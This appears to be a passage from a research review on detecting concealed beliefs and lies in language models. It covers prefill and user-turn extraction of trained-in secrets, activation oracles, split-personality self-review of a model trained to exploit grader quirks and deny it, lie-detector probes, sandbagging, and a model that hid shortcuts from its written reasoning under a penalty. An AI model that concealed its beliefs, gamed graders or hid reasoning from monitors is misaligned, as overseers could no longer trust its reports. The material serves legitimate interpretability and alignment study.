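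A small language model, the auditor, had to guess each secret and could use two kinds of help. The first was questioning, which here includes any method that uses only the model's text. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, since its training in secrecy applied mainly to its own replies. The second kind of help was interpretability tools, which show what a network represents. One of these, the logit lens, treats the activations at a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and lists the words they would make most likely.

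When the auditor asked for the secret directly and had the model continue a prepared answer, the model revealed the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Interpretability tools also helped, but less. Almost nothing revealed the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for the word in another language worked noticeably better. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), questioning and interpretability tools had each revealed the secret word of a similar model.

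The comparison favours questioning. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret often doesn't appear in the activations then. People also hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Someone who is thinking about lunch still believes that Paris is in France. If a belief were a pattern of activations, the model would lose its belief about the user's gender whenever it refused to discuss it, and regain it when next asked for advice. It makes more sense to say that the weights store the belief and that activations sometimes express it.

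### Describing activations in words

A researcher can train a language model, or "oracle", to answer questions about another model's activations, rather than look for one property at a time. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into the oracle's input in place of words, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples. In some it had to answer questions about a model's instructions, and in others it had to predict the text just before or after the place the activations came from. None of the training activations came from a secret-keeping model.

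They then tested oracles on Cywiński's models. With a single question, an oracle found the hidden instruction 59% of the time and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 52% and 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Prepared answers still had a much higher success rate for the hidden instruction.

An oracle's answer may depend more on the oracle than on the model it describes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. This is a serious possibility for the hidden instruction, because the prompt contains it in encoded form and an oracle that recovered the encoded text might decode it itself. It is less likely for the secret word, which was not in the prompt.

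Oracles also don't measure credences. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often give wrong answers and usually answer even when they have little information. An oracle's answer that "The user is female" could reflect a firm belief in the model, a weak one or none at all.

### A second personality that reviews the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had a model report on itself. They added a small set of extra weights that stayed off while the model answered a user, then switched them on to have the model review its answer as an "honest persona". They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how graders score answers, and to deny doing so. One such quirk was that graders prefer answers that mention the populations of countries.

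| Reviewer | Affected answers it flagged | Clean answers it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Dietz and colleagues conclude that the honest persona has access to latent knowledge. It must have some, because its reviews often described the quirks correctly and ordinary Llama had no information about them. But the table doesn't show that the persona knows why the model wrote a particular answer. The persona has nearly the same weights as the model, so it could know the list of quirks and recognize one in the text without knowing why it was there. It also often listed the quirks when asked about itself in an empty conversation, where there was no answer to explain. A useful control would be to have the persona review answers that contain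 the same quirks but were written by a different model for other reasons.

The most accurate reviewer, at 96.0% overall, processed the answer again with the extra weights applied. In one variant, the extra weights acted only on the review, so the activations for the answer stayed as they were when the model wrote it. This variant came closer to reading the original computation, but its overall accuracy was lower, between 84.8% and 87.3%.

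Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that another language model wrote the sample reviews in their training data, and that nobody knew what the reviewed model had been "thinking". If a review includes a confession to a motive the model never had, training on it teaches the persona to make convincing confessions. The researchers filtered the data to reduce this, but the filters also relied on an outside judgment of what the model was aware of.

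### A belief or a habit of speech

Training can make a model say something it doesn't believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. They looked at seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to deceive, and in most of them found little evidence of a belief behind the behaviour. The developers of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose.

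The secret about the user's gender had some of the best support. Cywiński and colleagues had found that their model used it on new questions about as well as a model that had been told the gender. Cooney and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French. "Pleased" is *contente* for a woman and *content* for a man, so the translation can show which gender the model assumes. In these tasks, the model trained to treat users as women still assumed a man 23% of the time.

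A result from Karvonen and colleagues looks even more like a habit of speech. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. The models were right more than 80% of the time when asked to name someone's favourite food, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. A person who answers "pizza" when asked what Maria likes, but can't say whether Maria likes pizza, has memorized a phrase. A probe or an oracle that detects no belief about Maria's tastes in such a model may therefore be correct.

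Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only cases where the model mentioned the secret in its reasoning. A model might write in its reasoning that the user is a woman, then tell her that it has no information about her gender. In new tasks, their two base models assumed the intended gender 60% and 78% of the time. They then tested lie detectors that don't read the reasoning, first on models prompted to lie and then on the trained ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50.

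| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUC was still 0.75, so part of the problem was a badly placed threshold, as with the model that always said yes. An AUC of 0.75 is still far too low to say with confidence what one of these models believes. Another language model that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

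The researchers recognize that the problem is circular. To show that a model is lying, they have to show that it believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The model's written reasoning doesn't solve this, because the training examples included reasoning, so "I know the user is a woman" might also be a habit of speech. The translations are better evidence, since the model had to apply the belief in a task it hadn't been trained on.

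The evidence that a belief was successfully planted is largely the model's behaviour in new situations. An interpretationist can accept this standard, but for a representationalist the behaviour is only evidence of an internal state, which limits what these experiments can prove. If a probe disagrees with the behaviour, the researchers will count the probe as wrong, even if it has read the internal state correctly. Slocum and colleagues add probes to avoid relying on behaviour alone, but using their models to validate the same probes would be circular.

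Despite the circularity, a planted belief is a good test of a new method when several independent signs indicate that it is there. Melting ice became a trusted temperature standard partly because many thermometers gave the same reading in it. The belief that cakes bake at 450 °F has similar support, since the training documents, the oven code, the debates and probes trained on other subjects all point to it. The biographies lack such support, because two ways of asking the same question gave different results.

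### Planted and unplanned concealment

Even a well-planted secret may differ from one that a model acquires without anyone intending it. Cywiński and colleagues trained each secret in a single round of examples, and they expect secrets that arise in longer and more varied training to be spread more widely through the network and harder to find. The choice of training data also affected their results. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and user-gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations, and interpretability tools did unrealistically well on the secret word.

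The evidence is mixed on whether it matters how a model came to deceive. When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the secret about gender in a prompt, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and it did worse on models with the secret trained in. Jayabahu first found a large difference between a model that had learned to deceive from rewards and one instructed to deceive, but the instructed model also deceived less reliably. In pairs of other models that behaved alike, the difference at the point of answering disappeared.

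A small training run at Google, part of the work on Gemini 4 Argon, is a less scripted example. A penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned, even though the penalty gave it no sample denials to copy. Models trained under such pressure would be a more realistic test than models trained on a script, but they would be harder to use because researchers would have no script from which to tell what the models were concealing, if anything.

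The honest persona did very badly at detecting invented statistics unless its training had included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, a method that works on every secret-keeping model could still miss invented figures, because the network would contain no contrary belief to find.

The tests also leave out concealment that no current method can detect. Researchers accept a model as a test case only after some method has revealed its belief, through its reasoning, a translation or a prepared answer. If none of these revealed the belief, researchers could not tell a model that concealed it from one in which the planting had failed, and would exclude both.
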